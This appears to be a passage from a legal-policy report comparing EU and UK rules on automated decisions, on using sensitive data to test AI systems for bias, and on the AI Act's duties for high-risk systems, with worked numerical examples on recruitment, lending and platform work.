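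The police and the intelligence services have separate rules. A police decision counts as significant only if its effect is adverse. Police forces can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, provided that someone is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is looser, because their decisions fall outside the rules on entirely automated decisions if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if no one uses it.

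| Question | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Grounds for automating a decision | A contract, an authorising law or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except a recognised legitimate interest |
| Human involvement | No definition in the text; regulators expect power to change the outcome | Must be "meaningful"; ministers can define this further |
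| Score bought from another company | Is itself a decision if the buyer draws strongly on it | No court ruling on the new articles |
| Decisions using health or ethnicity data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, in addition to one of the grounds above | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or legal basis |
| Decisions using sex or age | The general ban | The general permission |
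| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest; an authorising law sets its own | The same three, plus information about the decision, whatever the ground |

A company that operates in both the EU and the UK can apply the EU standard everywhere, which Hogan Lovells describe as simpler, or keep separate procedures, which they describe as more flexible. A recruiter that runs one tool for Dublin and Leeds will probably gain little from the extra freedom in Leeds if it has to employ reviewers for Dublin anyway, while a lender with only British customers gains more.

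### What is left to equality law

The UK's stricter rule applies only to special category data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The EU's general ban has no such limit, so it also covers decisions based on sex or age. Article 22B does not stop a UK employer from letting software reject applicants based on their age, which leaves only the fairness principle and the Equality Act to restrict the practice.

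The Equality Act's substantive protections are strong, but the applicant has to discover the problem and go to a tribunal. Article 22C does little to help her. The screening tool in the earlier example rejected 580 applicants. If 5% of them asked for human intervention, a recruiter would look at 29 cases and the other 551 rejections would stand. The recruiter might correct several mistakes and still miss the gap between men and women, which appears only when someone compares the rates for all applicants. An audit of the whole tool would find it, but Article 22C does not require one.

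The tighter rule is most useful for face recognition. Software that checks a courier's selfie against an account photo uses biometric data to identify someone, and biometric data used this way is special category data. If Uber Eats removed a courier today because of a failed check, with no meaningful human involvement, it would have to meet a condition in Article 22B. Manjang and Uber disagreed about whether people had been involved in his checks. The outcome of such a dispute would now decide whether the courier had any rights under Articles 22B and 22C, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

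The tighter rule is less clear about traits that a model infers. Article 9 of both GDPRs covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the CJEU reads this broadly. In August 2022 it held in a Lithuanian case that Article 9 covers publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could disclose the official's sexual orientation. In October 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines on Amazon are health data, even if the customer is only probably the patient. British courts need not follow either judgment, and the ICO looks at whether the model reveals the trait clearly enough.

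Which British rule applies to the lender that marks down certain postcodes depends largely on how reliably its data reveals a person's ethnic origin. Asian people make up 47% of applicants from those postcodes but only 10% of all applicants. Postcode is therefore closely related to ethnicity, but a guess that any one of these applicants is Asian would be wrong more often than right. A British court would be unlikely to hold that the postcode reveals ethnic origin, and an EU court might well agree. In that case the looser British rule would apply, and the applicants would need to bring an indirect discrimination claim. If the model combined surnames, first languages and places of birth, it could identify ethnic origin almost person by person, and Article 22B would probably apply.

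This gives lenders a reason to delete the ethnicity column, because only the looser rule then applies. But deleting it also removes the data they would need to check whether the remaining variables act as proxies for ethnicity.

### The regulator's guidance and code

From 31 March to 29 May 2026, the ICO consulted on draft guidance about the new articles (ICO, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), the ICO described the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Hogan Lovells reported that the ICO expected to finish the guidance in summer 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new guidance is final.

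The draft distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while an organisation is making a decision, and if it is meaningful, the new articles do not apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when someone turned down by software requests it. Hogan Lovells explain that this later reviewer needs the authority, competence and discretion to change the result. Otherwise a company could claim to have offered a review by someone with no power to reverse the decision.

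The draft also narrows the gap with the EU on explanations. Under the draft, organisations should tell people which aspects of their case influenced the decision, and a copy of the privacy notice is not enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026). This is close to what the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Hogan Lovells note that the Dutch data protection authority published its own draft on explanations three weeks after the ICO, and that it too distinguishes a general account of a system from an explanation of one decision. Rejected applicants in Leeds and Rotterdam may therefore receive similar explanations, even though the UK and the EU set different conditions for letting software reject them.

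With the guidance, the ICO published a report on recruitment, for which it had engaged with more than 30 employers. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) says the ICO found serious shortcomings in their safeguards, risk assessments and transparency. The ICO also warned that recruitment tools can introduce bias. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) lists some of its advice, including asking developers how they tested for bias before buying a tool and considering a monthly bias review. Monthly reviews would catch the gap that individual challenges miss, but the ICO presents them as good practice, so skipping them does not in itself break the law.

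A code of practice on AI and automated decisions should carry more weight, because courts and the regulator must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant. Ministers made regulations in 2026 that require the ICO to write one. According to Shadow AI Watch's *UK ICO AI ADM code of practice*, it will cover all AI systems that process personal data, in every sector, except for processing by the intelligence services, and the ICO must consult on it and put it to a review panel. Slaughter and May expected the code during 2026, but the ICO has not yet issued it, so British organisations have had only a draft to guide them in the first ten months under the new rules.

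### The arguments for and against the British change

The government said it wanted a "more permissive framework" (quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*). Ministers argued that the old article's narrow exceptions and uncertain terms discouraged organisations from using automation that would save time and money. They also argued that people would keep the protections that matter most to them, namely finding out about a decision and having a person review it. They estimated that the whole Act would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but it also covers areas such as digital identity and a register of underground pipes, so the figure is of little use for judging the rules on automated decisions.

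A better argument for the change is that the old exceptions did not protect people well. Someone who needs a loan will tick a consent box if the lender requires it. Human involvement does not guarantee fairness either, since recruiters have their own biases and a tired recruiter may simply accept the score. If so, a company could satisfy the old rule by adding a human reviewer without improving its decisions.

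Open Rights Group and other campaigners object that the change moves the burden from the organisation to the individual. Before February 2026, a company needed a justification before it automated a decision. Now it may go ahead, and the person affected has to notice, understand the information they receive and find time to complain. The people least able to do this, such as those with little English or little free time, may also be the most likely to be wrongly rejected.

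The disagreement depends largely on how many people use the safeguards, and there are no figures yet for the new regime. The campaigners have the stronger case on discrimination, because individual complaints are badly suited to detecting differences between groups. The old article did not require companies to measure those differences either, but it kept some decisions away from software and made companies write down why automation was necessary. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* accepts that automated decisions raise questions of fairness and accountability as well as offering efficiencies, but it measures only the effects of the guidance, not those of the Act.

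### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The amended Article 22 would have allowed solely automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied, instead of beginning with a right. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, described this as moving away from the general ban. That slightly overstates the change, because decisions outside the exceptions would have remained unlawful.

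The larger change was to the contract exception, where the Commission wanted to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The letting agent in Dublin with ten applicants could then have automated the rejections, subject to the usual safeguards. For lenders, landlords and employers, whose decisions nearly always concern a contract, the EU rule would have come close to the British one.

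The first compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* called the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards. But the Council's later draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the opening words about a right while appearing to keep the Commission's wider contract exception. Under its preamble, a company may automate a decision even if a person could also take it, but when choosing between equally effective automated methods it should use the less intrusive one.

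Ambassadors failed to agree on the package on 7 October 2026 but adopted a negotiating mandate on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Accounts of the final text focus on cookies, the definition of personal data and AI training. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22, and the late change to the GDPR part that Rijo records is a review of the burden on small companies. The mandate therefore probably follows the June wording, which restores the right and widens the contract exception.

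The European Parliament has no position yet, so talks with the Council cannot begin. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects a position in February 2027. In March 2026, national leaders asked for agreement on all the simplification packages by the end of the year, which is no longer possible for this one. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the current Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it remain the law.

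### Other changes to the GDPR in the package

A less noticed part of the Omnibus could make discrimination harder to prove. People who suspect a biased system often begin by asking the company for their data. In October 2023 the CJEU held that a German patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them to sue the dentist. The Commission proposed to let companies refuse requests, or charge for them, if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council's June draft requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, which is a harder test to meet. But the preamble also appears to treat a request as abusive if the person intends to harm a judicial procedure. A rejected applicant gathering evidence for a tribunal has no such intention, though an employer could use the phrase to delay her.

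The British reform of access requests is simpler. Under the 2025 Act, an organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search for the data, and the person's motive for asking does not matter.

The Omnibus would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, by confirming that a company may treat this as a legitimate interest. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) called the October text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, arguing that the commercial interests of AI companies would generally prevail. The June draft is more guarded and keeps the other conditions, including that the individual's interests must not override the company's. The provision concerns how a company builds a model, so a lender that then used the model to refuse loans automatically would still have to comply with Article 22.

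The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which White reports they had opposed since February. Under that definition, a scoring company that held only coded records could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

### The Platform Work Directive

Couriers and drivers who work through apps will have stronger protection in the EU than Article 22 provides. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees. They cover software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one, so a platform cannot avoid them by having someone approve the result.

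Under the directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision, and the worker can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Workers are also entitled to know the software's main criteria and how much each one counts.

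Platforms may not process personal data to infer a worker's racial or ethnic origin, migration status, religion, disability, health, trade union membership or sexual orientation, among other things. For platform work, this list settles the question about inferred traits that Article 9 leaves uncertain. Like the list of special categories, it omits sex and age, but the directive deals with them through regular evaluations. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it where necessary.

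The UK has no equivalent, and the directive is not on the list of EU laws that Northern Ireland must follow. If a delivery app's face check fails a courier in Dublin, a person has to decide whether to remove him. In Oxford the software could remove him if the company met one of the conditions in Article 22B, and he would then have to ask for a person to look at his case. The difference is greater if the app removes a courier for slow deliveries. That decision would involve no special category data, so British law would let the software make it without meeting any of those conditions, provided that the company had a lawful basis and the courier could challenge the decision afterwards. If the app tended to remove older couriers because they cycle more slowly, the Dublin platform would have to look for that pattern in its regular evaluation. In Oxford an older courier would have to notice it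 and bring an age discrimination claim.

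## 2024 to 2026: using sensitive data to test AI for bias

A delivery company can use couriers' ages to check whether its software removes older couriers more often than younger ones. To check whether the software removes Black couriers more often than white ones, the company needs to know each courier's ethnic origin, which Article 9 of both GDPRs generally forbids it to process. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) describes this as a dilemma, because the law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity and expects developers to check their systems for it, yet generally prohibits collecting data about those grounds.

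The law restricts the use of sensitive data because a list of applicants' religions or illnesses can leak, and an employer can misuse it. Both the EU and the UK allow testers to use such data under certain conditions. The EU has written a rule specifically for AI, while the UK relies on an older, general rule about equality monitoring.

### How guesswork blurs a gap

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the UK regulator audited companies that make AI recruitment tools. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, reports in its article *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* that several of these companies had no real data on their candidates' characteristics and, instead of asking, predicted gender and ethnicity, often from names.

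Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 200 ethnic minority applicants and 400 of 800 white applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor who lacks ethnicity data uses software that guesses it from names. Assume the software misclassifies 20% of the minority applicants as white and 10% of the white applicants as minority, and that these errors are unrelated to whether an applicant passes.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
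|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, true | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| White, true | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Minority, as guessed | 160 + 80 = 240 | 48 + 40 = 88 | 37% |
| White, as guessed | 40 + 720 = 760 | 12 + 360 = 372 | 49% |

The measured gap is 12 points, so the guesswork has hidden about two-fifths of the true one. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

Here p is the share of people labelled minority who really are, and q is the share of people labelled white who really are. In the example, p is 160/240, or 67%, and q is 720/760, or 95%, so the auditor measures 61% of the true gap. Guessing ethnicity from postcodes can be worse. In the earlier lending example, 400 of 1,000 Asian applicants and 450 of 9,000 white applicants lived in certain postcodes. If an auditor labelled everyone there Asian and everyone else white, p would be 47% and q 93%, and a 20-point gap would look like an 8-point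 gap.

The formula fails if the tool reacts to names or postcodes. Suppose it passes 25% of the people whose names the software labels minority and 50% of everyone else. The auditor measures a gap of 25 points, but the true gap is 17.5, because some minority applicants have names that the tool does not penalise and some white applicants have names that it does. So an auditor who doesn't know how the tool works cannot tell whether the guessed labels make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. Estimating the error rates would require true ethnicity data for at least a sample of applicants.

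Inferring sensitive data instead of collecting it does not avoid Article 9 either, because the ICO treats data produced by profiling people in order to infer a special category as special category data, even if the inference is wrong. After its audits, the ICO instructed the companies to collect accurate information from candidates (ICO, 2024). One company already did this, and the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* commends it for asking candidates for optional demographic details and using them only to monitor bias.

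### Article 10(5) and the proposal to replace it

The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Article 10(5), which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains, would have let these providers use special category data where strictly necessary for that work.

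Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act would have helped the vendor of a recruitment tool, but not the employer using it or a council that scored permit applications with a system outside the high-risk class. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU deleted it six days earlier, so it never applied.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) of the AI Act with a new Article 4a, open to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The proposal also lowered the standard, requiring processing to be only "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for other systems.

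The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider permission in principle, reasoning that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that undetected bias may harm more people than the testing does. But they wanted to restore the strict necessity standard to prevent abuse, and to limit the permission for other systems to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects, with examples in the preamble. They also found the drafting unclear about whether all providers and deployers would now have a duty to look for bias.

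### What Article 4a allows

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on 27 July 2026 and met most of these requests. It restored the strict necessity requirement for everyone, and its preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. It did not explicitly require the bias to be serious.

Two groups can use Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use special category data as far as is strictly necessary for the bias work that Article 10 requires of them. That duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 4a already applies so that they can prepare. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may use such data where strictly necessary to deal with possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.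 The article emphasises cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, such as when a lender trains its next model on data about the customers its last one accepted. The article does not require this second group to test for bias.

The two tests cover much the same biases, so the main difference is that the first group has a duty to look for them. The reference to fundamental rights helps a landlord that wants to test software for bias against disabled tenants, because the EU's equality directives do not cover disability outside work.

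Both groups must meet six conditions, in addition to the ordinary requirements of the GDPR.

| Condition in Article 4a | For an employer testing a recruitment tool by ethnicity |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | Invented CVs can show whether the tool reacts to a name, but not how many real applicants of each group it rejects |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and keep the data out of other systems |
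| Strict, documented control of access, with confidentiality obligations | Only named staff can open the file |
| No transmission, transfer or other access by other parties | The employer cannot simply give the file to the vendor |
| Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The next test may need new data |
| Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | The employer writes down its reasons |

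DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says Article 4a may give companies a clearer route to testing systems for recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and healthcare triage. The ban on sharing the data could narrow that route. Ruohonen concluded that the same wording in Article 10(5) would bar a European developer from sending the data to overseas researchers who specialise in removing bias. Article 4a does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor that works only on the employer's instructions.

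The answer affects how much a test can reveal. Suppose an employer has 40 minority applicants, of whom 30% pass. Random variation alone gives that rate a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A vendor that pooled data on 2,000 such applicants from 50 employers would have a margin of about 2 points. The vendor may be able to solve the problem by asking candidates for the data directly.

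Deleting the sensitive data causes a similar difficulty. Ruohonen notes that developers often keep retraining a model after launch, so a correction may stop working months later. They could keep their statistical results, but they would need new sensitive data for each check.

### The UK's equality monitoring condition

In the UK, paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* allows an organisation to use certain special category data where necessary to identify or keep under review whether groups have equality of opportunity or treatment, "with a view to enabling such equality to be promoted or maintained". It does not mention AI, and an employer can use it to check a model, a written exam or its managers' decisions.

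Paragraph 8 covers only four kinds of data: racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, and sexual orientation. It does not apply if the organisation uses the data for measures or decisions about a particular person, or if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone can also give the organisation written notice to stop using their data, and it must do so within a reasonable period.

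The ICO accepts that AI testing can meet this condition. Its example is an employer whose CV-scoring system does not use religion, but where previous jobs and qualifications may act as proxies for it because some religious groups have historically been shut out of certain professions. The employer asks a sample of applicants about their beliefs and compares the system's results across religious groups. The employer also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR and, in almost all cases, a written policy on how it handles the data. A university researcher who labels faces by race to test face recognition can rely on the separate condition for research.

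Paragraph 8 refers to identifying and reviewing inequality, but not to correcting a model. The ICO says organisations may need sensitive data to retrain a model as well as to test it, and that retraining on more diverse data does not involve making decisions about individuals. On that view, the exception for decisions does not prevent retraining. But a court might hold that paragraph 8 covers only detection, because the condition is about keeping equality under review. Article 4a, by contrast, expressly mentions correction.

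The UK government's 2021 consultation, *Data: a new direction*, raised the idea of a specific condition for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI, and in 2022 the government planned to add one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not include it and left the monitoring condition unchanged. The ICO has updated its guidance to note that the Act's data protection provisions are in force, but the guidance still says that no condition in Article 9 is specifically about testing AI for discrimination. The July 2026 call for evidence, which asked how organisations handle special category data, has not yet led to a change. Ministers could add a condition by regulations, without another Act of Parliament.

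### The same audit in Dublin and Leeds

An employer that uses one recruitment tool in both cities has to follow two sets of rules if it wants to compare pass rates by ethnic group. It can't rely on Article 4a for the Leeds applicants, because the substantial public interest exception in the UK GDPR requires a basis in UK law.

| Question | Dublin: Article 4a | Leeds: equality monitoring condition |
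|---|---|---|
| What can the employer test? | AI systems and models | Any way of treating people, with or without AI |
| Which sensitive data? | All special categories | Ethnic origin, religion or belief, health, sexual orientation |
| How necessary must the data be? | Strictly necessary, with no effective alternative | Necessary |
| Can an outside auditor see the data? | Doubtful | Yes, under the ordinary data protection rules |
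| When must the employer delete it? | When it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends | When it no longer needs the data for monitoring |
| Can an applicant opt out? | Only through the general rights in the GDPR | Yes, by written notice |

The "necessary" test in British law is easier to meet than the EU's "strictly necessary" test. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that "necessary" meant reasonably necessary, in a case about a man who wanted a Scottish council's pay figures to check whether it paid men and women equally. A British employer should still consider anonymous data first, because data protection law limits it to the personal data it needs, but it does not have to prove that every alternative would fail.

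The UK route is therefore wider for most audits, although it is older and has no AI-specific rule. It suits regular checks better, such as the monthly bias reviews that the ICO recommends for recruitment tools. Public authorities in Great Britain also have a reason to collect the data, because the public sector equality duty requires them to consider how their decisions affect different groups. EHRC's *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024) gives them guidance on combining the duty with data protection law.

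The UK route covers fewer types of data. An employer in Dublin that suspects its model marks down trade unionists can use Article 4a to test it, but one in Leeds would need another basis, such as explicit consent. The gap is more awkward in Belfast, where discrimination based on political opinion is unlawful but the monitoring condition does not cover political opinion data.

Consent is a weak substitute in either system. European regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely, because employers have so much power over them. Ruohonen treats consent as invalid for correcting a recruitment model. Even where consent is valid, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. If rejected applicants refuse more often, the audit will overstate their groups' pass rates.

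### Sex and age

An employer needs neither rule to test for bias by sex or age, because these are not special category data. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis, and Ruohonen suggests that its legal obligation not to discriminate may provide one. It must also tell people what it is doing and, if it uses information it already holds, such as dates of birth, check that the test is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data.

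Since *For Women Scotland*, an audit under the Equality Act in Great Britain has to group people by biological sex. If an employer records biological sex alongside the gender applicants give on their forms, the two answers together may reveal that someone is trans. The ICO says this may be special category data where it concerns the person's health. In that case, the employer would need the monitoring condition even to compare men and women.

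### When correcting the model is unlawful

After finding a gap, the employer has to decide what to do about it. The UK government's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision making* says there is an ethical obligation to act where bias may be causing harm. Equality law limits how the employer can act, and the ICO warns that some mathematical techniques for reducing bias may conflict with that law.

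Lowering the pass mark for one group, as in the earlier screening example, is direct discrimination against the people who lose their places unless the law permits it as positive action, meaning measures that help a disadvantaged group.

The EU equality directives allow member states to adopt positive action measures but do not require them, so a Dublin employer also needs permission in Irish law. The CJEU set limits on these measures in a series of cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar German rule because the employer still had to assess each candidate individually and could choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted rules that guaranteed interviews to qualified women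 in sectors where women were under-represented. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a woman to a better qualified man.

In Great Britain, section 158 of the Equality Act allows any proportionate action to help people overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, meet their different needs or increase their participation. It covers advertising to an under-represented group or offering its members training. It also applies outside work, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court relied partly on it to uphold a housing charity's policy of letting its homes to Orthodox Jews. A lender might rely on section 158 to raise every Black applicant's score, but it would struggle to show that this was proportionate if it could repair the model instead.

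Recruitment and promotion fall under section 159 instead, which allows a preference only between equally qualified candidates. The preference must be proportionate and cannot be a standing policy. In 2019, an employment tribunal ruled for Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom Cheshire Police had rejected. The force had treated 127 candidates who passed its selection process as equally qualified, then preferred those with certain protected characteristics. The tribunal did not accept that they were all equally qualified.

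That reasoning is a problem for an employer that uses scoring software, because the software gives candidates different scores, such as 81 and 74. The employer could argue that scores within the model's margin of error are equal, but a wide band would look much like the Cheshire pass mark. A program that automatically breaks ties in favour of one group is also hard to distinguish from a policy of favouring that group, which section 159 forbids. Under *Marschall*, an EU member state can allow a standing preference in ties, but not a fully automatic one, because someone must consider each candidate individually. EU law therefore allows more positive action in hiring than British law does.

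Data protection law is also an obstacle to setting different pass marks for different groups. The software would need each applicant's ethnicity when it makes the decision, and the UK monitoring condition does not cover decisions about particular people. Under Article 4a, the employer would have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias, so it could not keep using ethnicity as an input.

Safer corrections apply one formula to everyone. The developer can collect more examples from a group for which the model performs poorly, which may make the model more accurate as well as fairer. The developer can also give past cases from a neglected group more weight during training. A white applicant who passed under the old formula and fails under the new one might argue that the developer changed it because of race. The argument has some force, since race did influence the choice of formula,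 but the software would still apply the same criteria to every applicant. Neither the CJEU nor a British appeal court has ruled on such a claim.

Northern Ireland has used a much stronger measure. From 2001 to 2011 its police service recruited equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics to correct a severe shortage of Catholic officers. Because this was a fixed quota, the EU's employment directive contained a specific exception for it, and no recruitment tool could use that exception.

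Disability is different because the Equality Act lets an employer score a disabled applicant more favourably, and may require this as a reasonable adjustment. But the employer cannot rely on the monitoring condition, because it is using the applicant's health data to make a decision about her. It needs her explicit consent or another condition in Schedule 1. If no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, the employer must also satisfy Article 22B.

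## 2023 to 2026: AI rules and technical standards on bias

Article 4a of the AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias. Other articles will require some companies to look for it, but only in high-risk systems. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) quotes a European Commission estimate that these make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. The UK has no such statute, because ministers decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing laws and regulators. British and European experts still write technical standards together, so the UK and the EU could end up measuring bias in the same way.

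### The duties on high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists most of the uses that make a system high-risk. They include ranking job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who receives public benefits, and police work such as judging how likely someone is to offend. Software that only does narrow preparatory work in these fields can be exempt from the high-risk duties, but not if it profiles people. The duties therefore cover almost any system in these fields that scores individuals.

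The list's entry on credit excludes software that detects financial fraud, and its entry on biometrics excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. The selfie check that led to Pa Edrissa Manjang losing his Uber Eats account was software of the second kind. A courier in Dublin could argue that such a check is high-risk anyway, because Annex III also covers software that makes decisions about ending people's work. The company could reply that the check only verifies identity and that its staff decide whom to remove.

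Most of the duties fall on the provider. Article 9 requires it to identify the risks a system poses to fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures chosen in advance. The Commission's first draft of this article did not mention fundamental rights, and the member states added the reference in 2022.

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. Providers must examine the data for bias, act on what they find, and make sure the data sufficiently represent the people the system will be used on. In the ICO's example of a credit model trained mostly on male borrowers' data, the provider would have to notice the shortage of women and deal with it, perhaps by collecting more records.

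Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum and does not require a system to be equally accurate for men and women. However, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's results distort the data it learns from next. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but 60% of recorded offences come from one of them because police patrolled it more. If a program now sends 80% of patrols there, about 80% of next year's recorded offences will probably come from that district, and the program's prediction will seem correct. Providers must reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible, but this duty applies only to systems that keep learning after release. If a provider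 instead trains a new version each year, it has to look for the same problem when it examines the data under Article 10.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output too readily, and override or stop it. If software identifies faces at a distance, at least two trained people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Oversight helps individuals the software is wrong about, but it will rarely reveal a gap between groups. The same is true of the reviews that rejected applicants can request under the UK GDPR.

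Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and how they would respond, and send the results to the national supervisory authority. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, although Meding writes that it applies only to public bodies.

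In Great Britain the nearest equivalent is the public sector equality duty, which covers a different set of organisations.

| Who uses the software | Impact assessment under Article 27 in the EU | Public sector equality duty in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A council scoring benefit claims | Yes | Yes |
| A police force assessing the risk of reoffending | Yes | Yes |
| A bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | No |
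| A supermarket ranking job applicants | No | No |

People affected can enforce the British duty in court, but Article 27 gives a rejected borrower no claim of her own. Neither law requires private employers to assess beforehand how recruitment software will affect different groups, although much of the worry about biased software began with private recruitment.

### Checking the data and checking the results

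Meding, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, searched the EU AI Act for references to discrimination, fundamental rights, fairness and bias, and found only a loose connection with discrimination law. The Act does not define bias. Article 10 refers to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", but it concerns the data that go into a system, while discrimination law mainly concerns outcomes for people. Article 15 covers a system's results only when they feed back into it as input. Meding also thinks the Act tends to overlook bias from the algorithm's design.

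Balanced data can produce unbalanced results. In a hypothetical example, a vendor has data on 500 men and 500 women, and past managers rated half of each group suitable. The vendor uses this data to train a simple recruitment model that passes anyone with five years of unbroken employment, because this predicts suitability fairly well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 500 | 500 |
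| Rated suitable | 250 | 250 |
| Suitable, with five unbroken years | 220 | 130 |
| Unsuitable, with five unbroken years | 50 | 40 |
| Passed by the model | 270 (54%) | 170 (34%) |
| Correctly classified | 420 (84%) | 340 (68%) |

A check of the number of women and their ratings would find nothing wrong. The vendor could state an overall accuracy of 76%, which would not show the 16-point difference between men and women. The problem comes from choosing a rule that penalises career breaks, and comparing pass rates would reveal it.

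Meding's narrow reading of Article 10 fits its wording, but other parts of the Act make it hard for a provider to ignore results. Article 9 requires testing, and the technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". A provider that had never compared pass rates across groups would struggle to write that part, so in practice the Act probably requires some testing of outcomes. It does not specify how large a gap is too large.

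Meding also points out that providers may not know how customers will use their systems. A vendor could test a hiring tool on applicants to fifty large companies and find no gap between groups, but a small employer with a different mix of applicants could find a large one. The employer would be responsible for that gap under equality law, even if the vendor had met every duty in the AI Act.

The Act does little for people whom a system has treated unfairly. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even when a person took the final decision, a case Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover. The Act gives them no right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but in its February 2025 work programme it announced that it would withdraw both that proposal and the proposed equal treatment directive.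 Someone who loses a job because of a biased model still has to sue under discrimination or data protection law.

### Later dates and older systems

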